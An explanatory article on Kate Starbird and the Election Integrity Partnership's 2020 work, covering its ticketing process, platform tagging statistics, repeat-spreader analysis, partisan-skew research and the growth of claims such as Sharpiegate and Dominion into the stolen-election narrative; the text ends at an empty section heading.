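# Kate Starbird and the Election Integrity Partnership: the 2020 Project and "The Long Fuse"

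## How the partnership worked and what its ticket records show

The Election Integrity Partnership (EIP) was a coalition of four American research groups that tracked false and misleading claims about voting during the 2020 US presidential election. Its analysts searched social media for such claims, logged what they found, reported some of it to the platforms, and briefed journalists and election officials. In March 2021 the coalition published its findings in *The Long Fuse*, a report of about 290 pages. Kate Starbird, a University of Washington professor who studies online rumors, was one of the coalition's lead researchers. House Republicans later investigated whether the project had helped the federal government censor speech, and much of that argument is about how the EIP handled individual posts in the fall of 2020.

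Because of the coronavirus pandemic, states and counties hurriedly changed their voting procedures. Dozens of states made much more use of ballot drop boxes, and in Wisconsin the courts were still considering ballot deadlines in October. More than 10,000 local jurisdictions run American elections, and deadlines differ by state, so even an honest post could mislead a voter in another state. No federal agency was responsible for answering domestic falsehoods about voting. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helped protect election systems from hacking. The FBI investigated crimes, and the intelligence agencies watched for foreign interference.

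The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research center on the misuse of the internet, had funded four students to work as volunteer interns at CISA. The students noticed the gap and, in early summer, brought the idea of a clearinghouse to the observatory's leaders. The leaders consulted CISA, recruited partners, and formed the EIP on July 26, 2020, 100 days before the election.

### The partners and Starbird's place among them

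Stanford supplied the largest group. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, directed the observatory, and one of its graduate students, Isabella García-Camargo, managed the project. The second partner was the Center for an Informed Public (CIP) at the University of Washington, which Starbird had co-founded in 2019. The other two were Graphika, a company that maps online communities, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a think tank. The University of Washington counted about 120 participants. The coalition was not a legal entity and ran on good-faith agreements.

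Starbird came to the project from disaster research. As a doctoral student she used Twitter posts to build live maps of emergencies, including the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and around 2013 she began studying the rumors that spread during such events. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Interview of Kate Starbird* (2023), she described her team's work for the EIP as the same kind of real-time analysis, applied to an election. She led the team with two other founders of the CIP, Emma Spiro and Jevin West. They had nine students, three postdoctoral researchers, another faculty member, a data engineer and a communications specialist. Stanford, by comparison, hired 38 student analysts.

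The Washington team handled press requests for the whole partnership, except those about platform policies, which went to Stanford. It also tracked the Twitter accounts that repeatedly spread false claims.

Starbird's most visible contribution before the vote was *Uncertainty and Misinformation*, an October 26 forecast, written with Caulfield and six colleagues, of what people would see online on election night and in the days after. Democrats were choosing mail ballots more often than Republicans, and mail ballots take longer to count, so leads could shift from Republicans to Democrats after election day. The researchers predicted that political actors would present that shift as theft. They expected candidates to declare victory early, partisans to file affidavits and circulate bad statistics, and influencers to present ordinary mishaps with ballots as evidence of fraud. They also expected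 platforms that acted on such posts to be accused of censorship. The team reworked part of the forecast into a handbook for election officials, the Election Integrity Partnership's *EIP Election Official Briefing* (2020).

West called the election “surprisingly unsurprising” in *The 2020 election integrity partnership*, written that winter, and the EIP judged most of the forecast's predictions accurate, though both were assessing their own work. Some of the predictions were also fairly safe, since ballots go missing in every election, a point made in the forecast. The forecast also included a warning that frightening stories about COVID-19 might keep people from the polls, but only 1% of the cases the EIP logged that fall concerned the virus. The prediction about late-counted mail ballots was more specific and more useful, because it gave reporters an innocent explanation for the shift in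 vote totals before it happened.

### What counted as a case

The EIP confined itself to claims about voting, in four categories:

- Procedural interference covered false or misleading information about how, when or where to vote.
- Participation interference covered content that might scare or discourage people from voting, such as invented reports of long lines.
- Fraud meant content that encouraged people to cheat, for instance an offer to buy votes.
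- Delegitimization meant false or misleading claims that cast doubt on the results.

Analysts filed false accusations of fraud under delegitimization, not under the third label. They also logged calls to protest or violence, which Starbird told the committee were among the project's main concerns.

*Announcing the EIP*, published by the Election Integrity Partnership in July 2020, excluded claims about a candidate's character or conduct from the project's scope. In a later public statement, the partnership gave the controversy over Hunter Biden's laptop as an example of a subject it had left alone.

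Within that scope, the EIP used “misinformation” for any false, misleading or exaggerated claim, whatever the motive behind it. “Disinformation” was misinformation produced or spread deliberately to manipulate people. Under Starbird's definition, it remains disinformation even when someone who sincerely believes it passes it on. She told the House Judiciary Committee that CISA instead reclassified it as misinformation when the person spreading it did not know it was false. Her own group has since come to prefer “rumor”, meaning an unverified claim that may turn out to be true or false. Calling a claim misinformation requires judging its accuracy, which nobody can do in the first hours of a story.

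### The life of a ticket

The partnership logged each case as a "ticket" in Jira, a commercial program for tracking tasks. A ticket could cover one post, a story circulating on several platforms, or a batch of several hundred links. Analysts worked in four-hour shifts, from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Pacific time for most of the fall and for up to 20 hours a day around the election.

*The Long Fuse* describes how one case moved through the system. On October 13, a civil society group reported a Facebook post containing a screenshot with advice on marked ballots. The advice was well meant but did not hold everywhere. The group explained that in some states, a mark only flags a ballot for follow-up. A local board of elections had already replied, but people were still copying the text across Facebook.

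In the first stage, detection, a Tier 1 analyst worked through a standard list of questions (what the claim was, whom it targeted, how far and how fast it had spread), archived the post, and found that people had pasted the same words on other platforms. The analyst also looked for an outside fact-check and gave the case a provisional priority.

Tier 2 analysts, who were more experienced, then assessed the claim by trying to find out where it had started and whether anyone was coordinating its spread. In the October case, a Tier 2 analyst “tagged” Facebook and Twitter, which opened the ticket to staff at those companies so they could judge the post against their own rules.

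Tier 3 managers handled the last stage, mitigation. The manager on this ticket saw that the advice might confuse voters elsewhere and added the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that relayed reports between the EIP and state and local election officials. The ticket then sat in a monitoring queue until the platforms replied, which was enough for a Tier 1 analyst to close it as resolved. In its account of the case, the EIP does not say whether either platform labeled the post or took it down.

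Under the EIP's rules, analysts were to tag a platform only if a post appeared to break that platform's published policies, even if the post was misleading and in scope. But the published account of the October case includes no policy that the ballot advice had broken, and awareness is listed as one reason for the tag. Analysts may therefore have applied the rule more loosely than it was written.

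The company decided what to do about the post, as the Election Integrity Partnership stressed in its later statement. Critics can fairly answer that the EIP chose which posts to send to moderators and suggested that they broke the rules. Both descriptions are accurate, and the records may show how much influence the suggestions had.

Starbird testified that she did not "interface" with social media companies in her EIP role and that she saw Stamos as the project's leader, according to the Washington Examiner's *DHS-tied ‘misinformation’ researcher personally advised Big Tech on content moderation*. This fits the division of labor described in *The Long Fuse*. But Tier 3 managers came from the leadership of all four partners, and the published totals do not break down the tags by person or organization, so her account cannot be checked against them.

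### The counts

Between September 3 and November 19, 2020, the EIP processed 639 in-scope tickets. (West's figure of “more than a thousand reports” is evidently a wider count.) The work was heavily concentrated around the vote, with 142 tickets on election day.

Of the tickets, 72% involved delegitimization, 21% procedural interference and 15% participation interference; a ticket could belong to more than one category. Five tickets concerned fraud as the EIP defined it. The project set out to protect both people's ability to vote and their trust in the count, but spent most of its time on protecting trust.

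EIP staff opened 79% of the tickets themselves. CIS sent in another 16%, or 101 tickets, most of which came from election officials. These tended to concern practical problems. CIS raised half of all the tickets about fake official election accounts, and it also reported an email that led Arizona voters to a fake state website asking for their Social Security numbers. The remaining few percent came from organizations including the State Department's Global Engagement Center, the NAACP and the Democratic National Committee, which sent four reports. The EIP says it also invited the Republican National Committee on July 28 to take part and got no reply.

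Of the 639 tickets, 363 tagged at least one outside organization, such as a platform, CIS or a civil society group. The other 276 (43%) stayed inside the partnership. The four biggest platform companies usually answered when analysts tagged them.

| Company | Tickets tagged | Tickets answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Google (including YouTube) | 46 | 41 | 89% |
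| Twitter | 220 | 185 | 84% |
| Facebook (including Instagram) | 158 | 120 | 76% |

A response meant only that the platform had confirmed it was looking into the ticket. The response rates are probably a little low, since a platform could investigate a ticket without replying.

To find out what had happened to the posts, the EIP built a program that visited all 4,832 links in the tickets on December 7, 2020, and recorded what an American user would see. Platforms had acted on 35% of the links: 21% were labeled, 1% were behind a click-through warning, and 13% were no longer available. The other 65% showed no visible sign of action. TikTok had the highest rate of action, at 64%, all of it removals. Among types of claim, platforms acted most often on premature declarations of victory.

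A month after the election, most of the posts that the EIP passed on were still up and unmarked. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that platforms simply carried out the partnership's wishes. However, about one link in eight, or more than 600, had disappeared.

### How far the numbers can bear weight

The tickets reflect what 120 people were looking for. Managers assigned each analyst a state or a community to watch and gave priority to swing states. In *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election*, Bradshaw, Grossman and McCain (2023) describe an analyst who covered military and veterans' groups by searching for 12 keywords, listing the accounts that came up, and reading through their posts by hand during each shift. This method can find many false claims, but it can't show how common they were. Twitter appeared in 77% of tickets and Facebook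 in 46%, partly because both were easy to search. Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with conservatives, was hard to search and appeared in fewer than 5%. Washington was not a swing state but ranked third among the states that false claims targeted, probably because some states' officials sent CIS many reports while others sent few or none.

Similar caution applies to foreign interference, which figured in less than 1% of tickets. Starbird told the committee that researchers cannot tell foreign accounts from American ones using social media data alone. She had learned this from an earlier study of arguments about Black Lives Matter, in which she mistook Russian-run accounts for American activists until Twitter published a list of the Russian accounts.

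The EIP did not present itself as a fact-checker. Its analysts looked to outside sources where they could, but they found at least one outside fact-check for only 42% of the tickets. Some claims were too obscure for anyone to have checked. Other tickets could not be checked at all, such as those about an unconfirmed story from a whistleblower, or a call to violence, which is not a claim. The lack of an outside fact-check does not make the other 58% accurate, but it does mean that the EIP relied on its own judgment of whether they were misleading. *The Long Fuse* also gives the share with a fact-check as 34% for tickets with high engagement, 25% for medium and 18% for low. No mixture of those three can average 42%, so the overall figure and the breakdown must rest on different counts.

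After the election, two members of the EIP sorted each ticket independently, using a form with 10 questions and 71 possible answers, and a third settled their disagreements. The two gave matching answers 89% of the time. That sounds better than it is, because most of the 71 answers do not apply to any given ticket and two people who both leave a box empty count as agreeing. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

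κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the coders did no better than chance, and 1 means that they agreed on everything. The EIP's score was 0.629. From kappa and the raw agreement rate, chance agreement works out to roughly 72%, so the coders closed a little under two-thirds of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. Researchers commonly call this "substantial", as the EIP did, and it is good enough for broad totals. But coders disagreed most often over whether a post exaggerated the impact of a problem in the election process, and exaggeration is also the tactic that the EIP reported most, in 49% of tickets. Delegitimization is not among the five answers with the worst agreement, so its 72% figure is more reliable.

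The link check did not show whether a platform had removed a vanished post or the user had deleted it, so 13% is a ceiling on removals by platforms. For this reason, Bradshaw and her co-authors, who had all worked on the EIP at Stanford, excluded vanished posts from their study. They sorted 1,035 posts that were still live on Facebook and Twitter into 78 misleading claims and checked whether each company had treated all posts making the same claim alike. Each company had done so for about 70% of the claims, labeling either all of the posts or none. For the rest, the treatment varied, and the researchers mostly found no pattern. After Twitter put a warning on a tweet in which Donald Trump accused his opponents of trying to steal the election, supporters reposted it word for word. Twitter had labeled one of the 11 copies in the study. By contrast, Facebook labeled 54 of 55 posts claiming that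 Wisconsin had counted more votes than it had registered voters.

The EIP had reported every one of those posts, and the companies had confirmed receipt, so a report did not determine what a platform would do. It might still have made a label more likely, but the 35% cannot be read as the EIP's effect because nobody assembled a comparison group of similar posts that the EIP had not reported. Facebook and Twitter had both announced in October that they would label early claims of victory, so some posts in the category with the most action would probably have been labeled anyway. The EIP's later statement mentions two other cases of this kind. One was an advertisement identical to one that Facebook had already disabled. The other was a graphic from Democratic Party affiliates in Maryland with the wrong deadlines for requesting a mail ballot, which somebody else had already reported to Facebook.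 Comparing the dates on which labels appeared with the dates of the tags would help separate such cases from the ones where the EIP made a difference, but the December check recorded only how each link looked on a single day.

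## Which accounts spread false claims repeatedly

While logging tickets, EIP analysts kept finding the same Twitter accounts behind different stories. Five days before the election, they published a first count in *Repeat Offenders* (Election Integrity Partnership, 2020), which covered 43 misleading stories about voting. More than 600,000 users had tweeted about those stories, but over half of the retweets were of original tweets by 35 people or organizations. The team classed 20 accounts as repeat offenders because each had posted at least three tweets about any of the 43 stories that got at least 1,000 retweets each. An account could meet that test with three such tweets about a single story. For *The Long Fuse*, the team used a stricter test, a much larger set of tweets and the milder term "repeat spreaders".

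### From 859 million tweets to 153 incidents

The Washington team had been collecting tweets since August 15 through Twitter's streaming service, which delivered tweets containing chosen words as people posted them. The words included general terms such as "vote" and "ballots", places likely to make news, such as Detroit and Maricopa, and terms for voter fraud. The team added hashtags such as #stopthesteal as they emerged. By December 12 it had 859 million tweets.

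The researchers then narrowed the 639 tickets to 181, keeping those that belonged to the main stories in the report and had either drawn more than 1,000 tweets or received a high-priority rating from analysts. Some of these tickets concerned the same burst of posts, so the researchers combined the 181 into 153 incidents. For each incident, they wrote a keyword search and set a time window, adjusting both until the search caught most of the relevant tweets and little else. They pulled tweets from the large collection in three ways.

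| How the team found the tweets | Tweets and retweets |
|---|---|
| Tweets recorded in a ticket, with their retweets, quotes and replies | 5,888,771 |
| Tweets containing a link recorded in a ticket | 1,094,115 |
| Keyword searches | 14,914,478 |
| Total | 21,897,364 |

The team assembled its set of 21.9 million tweets for research after its real-time work had ended, though critics later presented the figure as a count of censored tweets. Analysts had logged fewer than 5,000 links during the fall, and the rest of the set came from retweets, replies and searches. It also contains corrections, because people debunking a rumor use much the same words as people spreading it.

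The largest incident, the false claim that Dominion Voting Systems machines had switched votes from Trump to Joe Biden, had 7.2 million tweets, about a third of the total. A broad incident covering the Stop the Steal slogan had 2.9 million, and the smallest incidents had under 1,000. Totals for the whole set therefore depend heavily on a few stories that began to spread widely after election day.

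### Sorting accounts by their audiences

The Election Integrity Partnership sorted accounts into left and right by looking at who retweeted them. It linked two accounts if at least seven users had retweeted each of them at least 20 times between September 1 and December 1. The researchers then used the Louvain method, a standard clustering technique, to find groups of accounts with many links among themselves and few to outsiders. After they set aside small and unrelated groups, two large communities remained. One was made up of pro-Trump politicians, media figures and influencers, along with many anonymous activist accounts. Left-leaning politicians and commentators, mainstream news outlets and a few smaller groups, including socialists, formed the other.

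The labels describe an account's audience, whose politics may differ from the account's own. Mainstream outlets were labeled left because their most active retweeters also retweeted left-leaning accounts. The team drew the map from all 859 million tweets, so the analysts' choice of tickets did not affect how an account was labeled.

In the 153 incidents, right-leaning accounts on the map received 17.8 million retweets and left-leaning accounts received 1.9 million. Right-leaning accounts got more retweets in 129 incidents, or about 85%, and left-leaning accounts got more in 23. Counting incidents is the fairer comparison because it gives a small story the same weight as the Dominion story.

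Even the left's 1.9 million retweets overstate its part in spreading falsehoods, since many of the tweets were fact-checks. When the former congresswoman Michele Bachmann claimed that filled-in ballots were being smuggled from China, the story got more retweets on the left than on the right only because people on the left were debunking it. Influential accounts on the right rarely posted corrections. Corrections appeared to slow a false claim about rejected ballots in Georgia, but a fact-check of a similar claim in Florida came more than 24 hours late and made no visible difference.

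### The 21 repeat spreaders

In the final report, an account counted towards an incident only if it had written a tweet about it that received more than 1,000 retweets. The EIP listed the accounts that had done this in 10 or more incidents. There were 21, all in the right-leaning community, and 15 of them were verified, meaning that Twitter had confirmed who ran them. Five examples give an idea of the range:

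| Account | Incidents | Tweets with over 1,000 retweets | Followers | Retweets in incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Woods | 27 | 36 | 2,738,431 | 403,950 |
| The Gateway Pundit | 25 | 45 | 424,431 | 200,782 |
| Donald Trump | 21 | 43 | 88,965,710 | 1,939,362 |
| James O'Keefe | 12 | 64 | 1,021,505 | 625,272 |
| Mike Roman | 10 | 10 | 29,610 | 128,726 |

Woods, an actor with a large conservative following, appeared in the most incidents. Trump tied for fourth, but he received more than three times as many retweets as anyone else on the list, and about as many as all the left-leaning accounts on the map combined. His row covers only tweets he wrote, but he also often retweeted other people's claims. Roman had fewer than 30,000 followers, so his 129,000 retweets presumably came from larger accounts passing his posts along. The EIP noted that many of the 21 accounts followed and promoted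 one another. Together, the 21 received 5.7 million retweets, about a third of the right-leaning total.

The incident counts are slightly less reliable than they look. The radio host Mark Levin appears in 12 incidents with only 10 qualifying tweets, so some tweets must have counted towards more than one incident.

The team also counted the incidents in which more than 500 tweets or retweets linked to a given website. The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing news site, came first with 46 incidents, and Breitbart second with 26. The Washington Post came fourth with 18. Among the mapped accounts, nearly all the original tweets linking to The Gateway Pundit came from the right, while 85% of those linking to the Post came from the left. People on the left mostly cited the Post and other mainstream outlets to rebut a claim.

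The same thing happened on Facebook, where the list of 12 pages and groups includes the left-leaning pages of the historian Heather Cox Richardson, NowThis Politics and StandwithMueller. They made the list mainly because they had tried to correct false stories. A high place on one of these lists therefore doesn't show that an account spread falsehoods. Someone has to read the posts to find out, and the Twitter table doesn't separate each account's misleading tweets from the rest.

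### Whether the choice of tickets explains the gap

Analysts at the Election Integrity Partnership decided which stories to log, so a critic could reasonably suspect left-leaning researchers of logging the right's false claims and overlooking the left's. The partnership partly conceded this, writing that the absence of left-leaning accounts among the 21 might reflect "our process for identifying them" as well as the kinds of false claims in circulation.

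The list of 21 is weaker evidence on this point than it appears. Woods's 27 incidents equal about a fifth of the 129 that the right led. A left-leaning account that took part in a fifth of the 23 incidents the left led would have had about five, short of the cutoff of 10. Because the analysts logged so many more right-leaning stories, a list of only right-leaning accounts was almost inevitable. The search terms used to collect tweets may have added to the imbalance, since many of them, such as #stopthesteal, reflected the right's version of events.

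The analysts also logged misleading stories from the left. One was a video of a crowded ballot room in Miami-Dade County, which people shared as a sign that Postmaster General Louis DeJoy was hiding votes for Biden. Another began with a true report that Republicans had set up unauthorized ballot boxes, but people added a false motive and exaggerated the effect. The left-wing group Occupy Democrats posted a picture of a Miami police officer wearing a Trump mask at a polling place and described the incident as part of an organized police effort to intimidate voters. The police department had already condemned the officer, and the EIP found no evidence of such an effort.

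In at least one case, the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP) criticized both sides over the same facts. After someone dumped bags of mail in a parking lot in Glendale, California, left-leaning users were the first to share the story, as a reason not to trust the Postal Service with ballots. Days later Tom Fitton, the head of the conservative group Judicial Watch, used it to argue for voting in person. The EIP's *Emerging Narratives Around ‘Mail Dumping’ and Election Integrity* faults both versions of such stories for exaggerating the effect of rare events and ignoring safeguards such as ballot tracking. This is some evidence that the EIP held both sides to the same standard, but a few examples can't show how many left-leaning stories its analysts missed.

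A later dataset from Starbird's group is larger but has the same problem. Kennedy, Wack and colleagues (2022), including Starbird, expanded the collection to 456 stories in *Repeat Spreaders and Election Delegitimization*; 307 of them cast doubt on the election. Hendrix (2022) reported in *Researchers Release Comprehensive Twitter Dataset of False Claims About The 2020 Election* that the dataset, ElectionMisinfo2020, contains more than 49 million tweets. Trump supporters were the main spreaders of four of the five largest groups of stories. Biden supporters were the main spreaders of the fifth, which concerned the Postal Service. Among the 100 accounts most often influential in stories casting doubt on the election, all but two supported Trump, according to *Repeat Spreaders and Election Delegitimization*. But the stories again came from reports that people had logged in the fall of 2020,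 so the dataset cannot serve as an independent check.

For the 2022 midterms, the group selected rumors more systematically. *ElectionRumors2022* (Schafer, Duskin et al., 2024) describes how student researchers searched daily for neutral words such as "ballot" and logged anything that might be an election rumor. Three experienced researchers later checked each rumor against written criteria and kept it only if it was unsubstantiated or authoritative sources contradicted it, which left 135 rumors. People still chose the rumors, but the written criteria make their choices easier for an outsider to question.

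### Evidence gathered by other means

Research that didn't use EIP tickets provides a better test of this pattern. For *VoterFraud2020*, Abilov, Hua and colleagues (2021) at Cornell and the Technion in Israel started with the phrase "voter fraud" and the matching hashtag, then added other hashtags that often appeared alongside them. They collected 7.6 million tweets and 25.6 million retweets between October 23 and December 16, which they estimated was about 60% of all posts using those terms.

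They then grouped users by who retweeted whom. One cluster of about 861,000 users mostly rejected the fraud claims, and another of about 837,000 promoted them. The promoters wrote about four times as many tweets. Nine of the ten news sources they shared most were right-leaning, while nine of the ten that the other cluster shared most were left-leaning. This supports the EIP's finding about fraud claims, but it doesn't show who spread more election falsehoods overall, because a search for "voter fraud" would miss most claims about postal sabotage or police intimidation.

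Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, matched 664,391 registered US voters to Twitter accounts and tracked what they shared from August to November 2020. Of these voters, 2,107 (0.3%) posted 80% of the group's links to fake news sites. Among these "supersharers", 64% were registered Republicans, a higher proportion than in any of the comparison groups. Their average age was 58, and 59% were women.

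Supersharers were ordinary voters, and about three-quarters of their posts were retweets. Most supersharers would never have appeared on the EIP's list, which required popular original tweets. In October 2020, the EIP found 931 similar accounts that had each retweeted at least half of its 43 stories. Both studies found that a small, right-leaning group did most of the spreading, but the partisan gap is much smaller among supersharers, more than a third of whom were not registered as Republicans.

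Baribi-Bartov and her co-authors classified whole websites as fake news, so the people who rated the sites could also be suspected of bias. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh 2024) describes a study in *Nature* that addressed this objection. The researchers sampled 9,000 politically active Twitter users from October 2020, half of whom had used a Trump hashtag and half a Biden hashtag. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 news sites for trustworthiness, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people then did the same. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. The researchers argued that, because the Trump group had shared more of these links, the difference in suspensions was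 not evidence of bias, although they did not rule bias out. They also warned that their sample did not represent conservatives or liberals in general.

Rating whole sites also misses cases where people use a true article from a reliable outlet to support a misleading story, as Goel, Green and colleagues point out in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*. The EIP caught such cases because its analysts started from the claim. Each method makes up for the other's main weakness, so it matters that both produced a gap in the same direction.

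Community Notes, the fact-checking program on X (formerly Twitter), allows a test that doesn't depend on researchers' choices or site ratings. Users propose notes on posts they consider misleading, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied 218,382 proposed notes on posts from January 2023 to June 2024. Republicans wrote 60% of the posts that drew a proposed note and 70% of the posts whose notes were approved, 2.3 times as many as Democrats. The gap was wider for approved notes, whereas the need for agreement across the divide should have narrowed it if partisan note-writers had caused it. Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample from the platform, so the gap was not simply due to Republicans posting more.

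This is the strongest evidence against the charge that the pattern comes from biased raters, though it covers a later period and all subjects, not only voting. Part of the selection problem also remains. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) leaves open whether such gaps come from biased selection or from real differences in what people post. Users who request notes, rather than write them, disproportionately pick posts by Democrats. A request shows only that someone doubts a post, so it is weaker evidence than a note that both sides accepted. But a firm answer would require a random sample of posts, each checked for accuracy by people from both parties, and none of these studies had one.

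Retweet counts are also limited because they depend partly on what the platform shows people. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), a study of the 2022 midterms, found that politically neutral accounts encountered election rumors in 6.0% of sessions using Twitter's algorithmic feed and 2.6% of sessions using the chronological one. Some of the reach that the EIP measured in 2020 may also have come from Twitter's recommendations, but the EIP's data cannot show how much.

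Recent work also suggests that the gap need not mean that conservatives care less about accuracy. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) traces it to the supply of news, using ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites out of 100 for reliability. In a random sample of tweets, the middle half of those linking to left-leaning outlets scored between 80 and 100, while the middle half of those linking to right-leaning outlets scored between 30 and 69.5. If people on both sides share whatever suits their party, those on the right will share more unreliable news because more of the outlets that suit them are unreliable. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) examined more than 10 million posts on seven platforms and found that a given user's links to lower-quality sites drew more engagement than the same user's links to better ones,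 even on left-leaning platforms.

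## How separate claims became the "stolen election" story before January 6

Analysts at the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP) spent the fall logging individual claims. On November 30, after live monitoring had ended, they began looking for the stories that connected those claims. One video of poll workers collecting ballots in California could lead to several false claims on different platforms, and the team counted these as a single incident. It then grouped similar incidents into narratives, such as the claim that people were dumping mail ballots. Several narratives contributed to what the EIP called a "meta-narrative", the broader story that Democrats had stolen the election.

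The researchers finished this work after January 6 and framed it as an answer to the question "how did we get here?" Answering that question in hindsight risks leaving out stories that led nowhere, but the EIP included some of them. Before the vote, many people on the left also expected Trump to steal the election. One post warning that the Proud Boys, a far-right group, planned to shoot Black Lives Matter protesters received more than 278,000 likes, but the violence that people on both sides feared did not happen on election day.

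### From mail in a ditch to a rigged election

In late September 2020, someone found mail in a ditch in Greenville, Wisconsin. Local reporters said it included absentee ballots, though state officials later said none were from Wisconsin. The Gateway Pundit copied a local station's story and added four sentences, beginning with "Democrats are stealing the 2020 election." Twitter users shared the article nearly 25,000 times, and the White House press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, cited the incident as evidence that mail voting was open to fraud. Most of the article repeated what local reporters believed at the time. Its claim about motive was unsupported, and a fact-check of the mail would not have addressed that claim.

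The Election Integrity Partnership (EIP) called a story bottom-up when influencers turned an ordinary event or post into a political story. In a top-down story, prominent people made the claim first. For example, on September 27, the activist group Project Veritas released a video linking Representative Ilhan Omar to illegal ballot collection. The video relied on unidentified sources and offered no verifiable evidence. Donald Trump Jr. posted his own copy within seven minutes, which made the EIP suspect that the Trump campaign had seen it in advance.

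The campaign also asked supporters, who had heard for months that the election would be rigged, to look for fraud themselves. On September 21, Trump Jr. called for volunteers to join an "Army for Trump", whose website included a form for reporting problems at the polls.

### Sharpiegate

Sharpiegate was the false claim that poll workers had given Trump voters felt-tip pens in order to spoil their ballots. It started from the fact that the ink bled through the paper. Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, used Sharpies because their ink dries quickly, and it had offset the columns on the two sides of the ballot so that a mark showing through would not affect a vote. Scanners rarely rejected these ballots, and election workers counted the rejected ones by other means.

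The first tweet about Sharpies that EIP analysts noticed came from Amy Jacobson, a conservative radio host in Chicago, on the morning of election day. Starbird and two Stanford colleagues later found that a Chicago voter had raised the problem half an hour earlier and received no response. Jacobson's posts drew only 578 retweets and quotes, but together with them made up 46% of the day's tweets about Sharpies. In Arizona, minutes after the polls opened, a voter posted a picture of a ballot with ink showing through and asked whether this was "electioneering", which got 19 retweets.

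Maricopa County responded while the story was still small. At 1:09 p.m. Arizona time, with the polls open, its elections department posted a Facebook video explaining that voters could use Sharpies. Some of the most popular replies came from people who said the county had canceled their ballots. This too had an innocent explanation, which was that an online database listed a voter's mail ballot as canceled once that person chose to vote in person.

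The claim became more accusatory that night. A right-wing activist posted a Facebook video in which a woman said that poll workers were forcing people to use Sharpies. Fox News then called Arizona for Biden, which gave Trump's supporters a loss to explain. Shortly after 11 p.m., a conservative activist with 41,500 followers tweeted "FRAUD IN ARIZONA". Half an hour later, another user tweeted the video, claiming that the pens were invalidating Trump votes. That tweet drew more than 18,000 retweets and quotes.

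An Arizona woman with few followers shared that post and begged somebody to listen. Nearly 9,000 people retweeted her. Hours later, she wrote that she had deleted her earlier tweets after reading the county's correction on a local news site.

Charlie Kirk, the founder of the conservative youth organization Turning Point USA, shared the story three times. He quoted the "FRAUD IN ARIZONA" tweet, retweeted the Arizona woman, and, once the claim was spreading widely, quoted another post and asked, "What's going on here?" By asking a question, he could pass the claim to a very large audience without vouching for it.

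The largest surge began the next morning. At 9:51 a.m., Matt Schlapp, a veteran conservative operative, tweeted that Sharpies were "apparently" invalidating ballots in Republican precincts. Trump's two adult sons and several conservative media figures spread his version. Over 90 minutes that morning, users posted more than 80,000 tweets about the pens, more than in the previous 24 hours.

Pima County, Maricopa's neighbor, had posted its own correction within about a minute of Schlapp's tweet. It told voters that machines could read felt-tip ink but that officials discouraged felt-tip pens because the ink could bleed through. Maricopa County said the manufacturer recommended Sharpies. Each statement may have been right for that county's ballots, but many people who replied to Pima asked why officials allowed the pens at all.

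The Election Integrity Partnership counted 822,477 tweets about Sharpiegate, more than for any other incident except Dominion and Stop the Steal. The total includes tweets correcting the claim but probably leaves out many others, because Twitter's limits on data collection kept the researchers from collecting roughly 30% of the Sharpiegate tweets on election day.

On the evening of November 4, protesters gathered outside the Maricopa County office where workers were counting ballots. Some carried long guns, and others waved Sharpies. They returned the next night, when the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones climbed onto a car and gave a speech. That same day, the Fox News host Maria Bartiromo tweeted the Sharpie claim alongside suspicious-sounding vote totals from Wisconsin and Michigan. The tweet drew 67,000 retweets and quotes. The Sharpie claim was now one of several, so disproving it did little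 to weaken the larger accusation.

### Dead voters, Dominion and Stop the Steal

As the count continued, people searched public records for more evidence. Some misread a Michigan website and concluded that dead or impossibly old people had voted, a claim that appeared in 486,096 tweets.

The story about Dominion Voting Systems also began with a real mistake. Antrim County, Michigan, reported several thousand of Trump's votes as Biden's. State officials blamed human error, and the county quickly corrected the results. On November 6, Republican Party chair Ronna McDaniel suggested that the software used there might have affected 47 other Michigan counties. The same day, Sidney Powell, a lawyer allied with Trump, told the Fox host Lou Dobbs that a secret CIA program had switched votes. She was drawing on an older conspiracy theory known as "Hammer and Scorecard".

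Trump first tweeted about Dominion on November 12. The same day, CISA published a statement that there was no evidence of any voting system deleting or changing votes. A week later, Georgia announced that an audit of its paper ballots had confirmed Biden's win in the state. The story continued despite the statement and the audit. Unlike a claim about a pen, which a voter can test, the claim that software changed votes without leaving a trace can't be disproved to a believer's satisfaction.

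"Stop the Steal" gave people with different theories a common slogan. The political strategist Roger Stone had used it in 2016, and the activist Ali Alexander was calling for protests under that name by September 2020. After the election, a Facebook group called STOP THE STEAL gained hundreds of thousands of members before Facebook shut it down on November 5. Alexander's website continued to promote rallies around the country, and on December 21 its newsletter urged supporters to come to Washington on January 6.

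The same claims also reached the courts. A postal worker in Erie, Pennsylvania, swore in an affidavit that his managers had backdated ballots. The House Oversight Committee said he withdrew the allegation when investigators questioned him, but Project Veritas disputes this.

Powell's Georgia lawsuit relied partly on Benford's law, a rule about the first digits of numbers in many large datasets. About 30% of the numbers should begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Posts about Milwaukee had treated it as proof of fraud that more of Biden's ward totals than expected began with 4, 5 or 6. But the law works only when numbers range widely in size, for example from tens to tens of thousands. Milwaukee's wards are too similar in size, and Biden won many of them by large margins. Judges dismissed Powell's case in Georgia and her similar cases in other states.

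### Participatory disinformation

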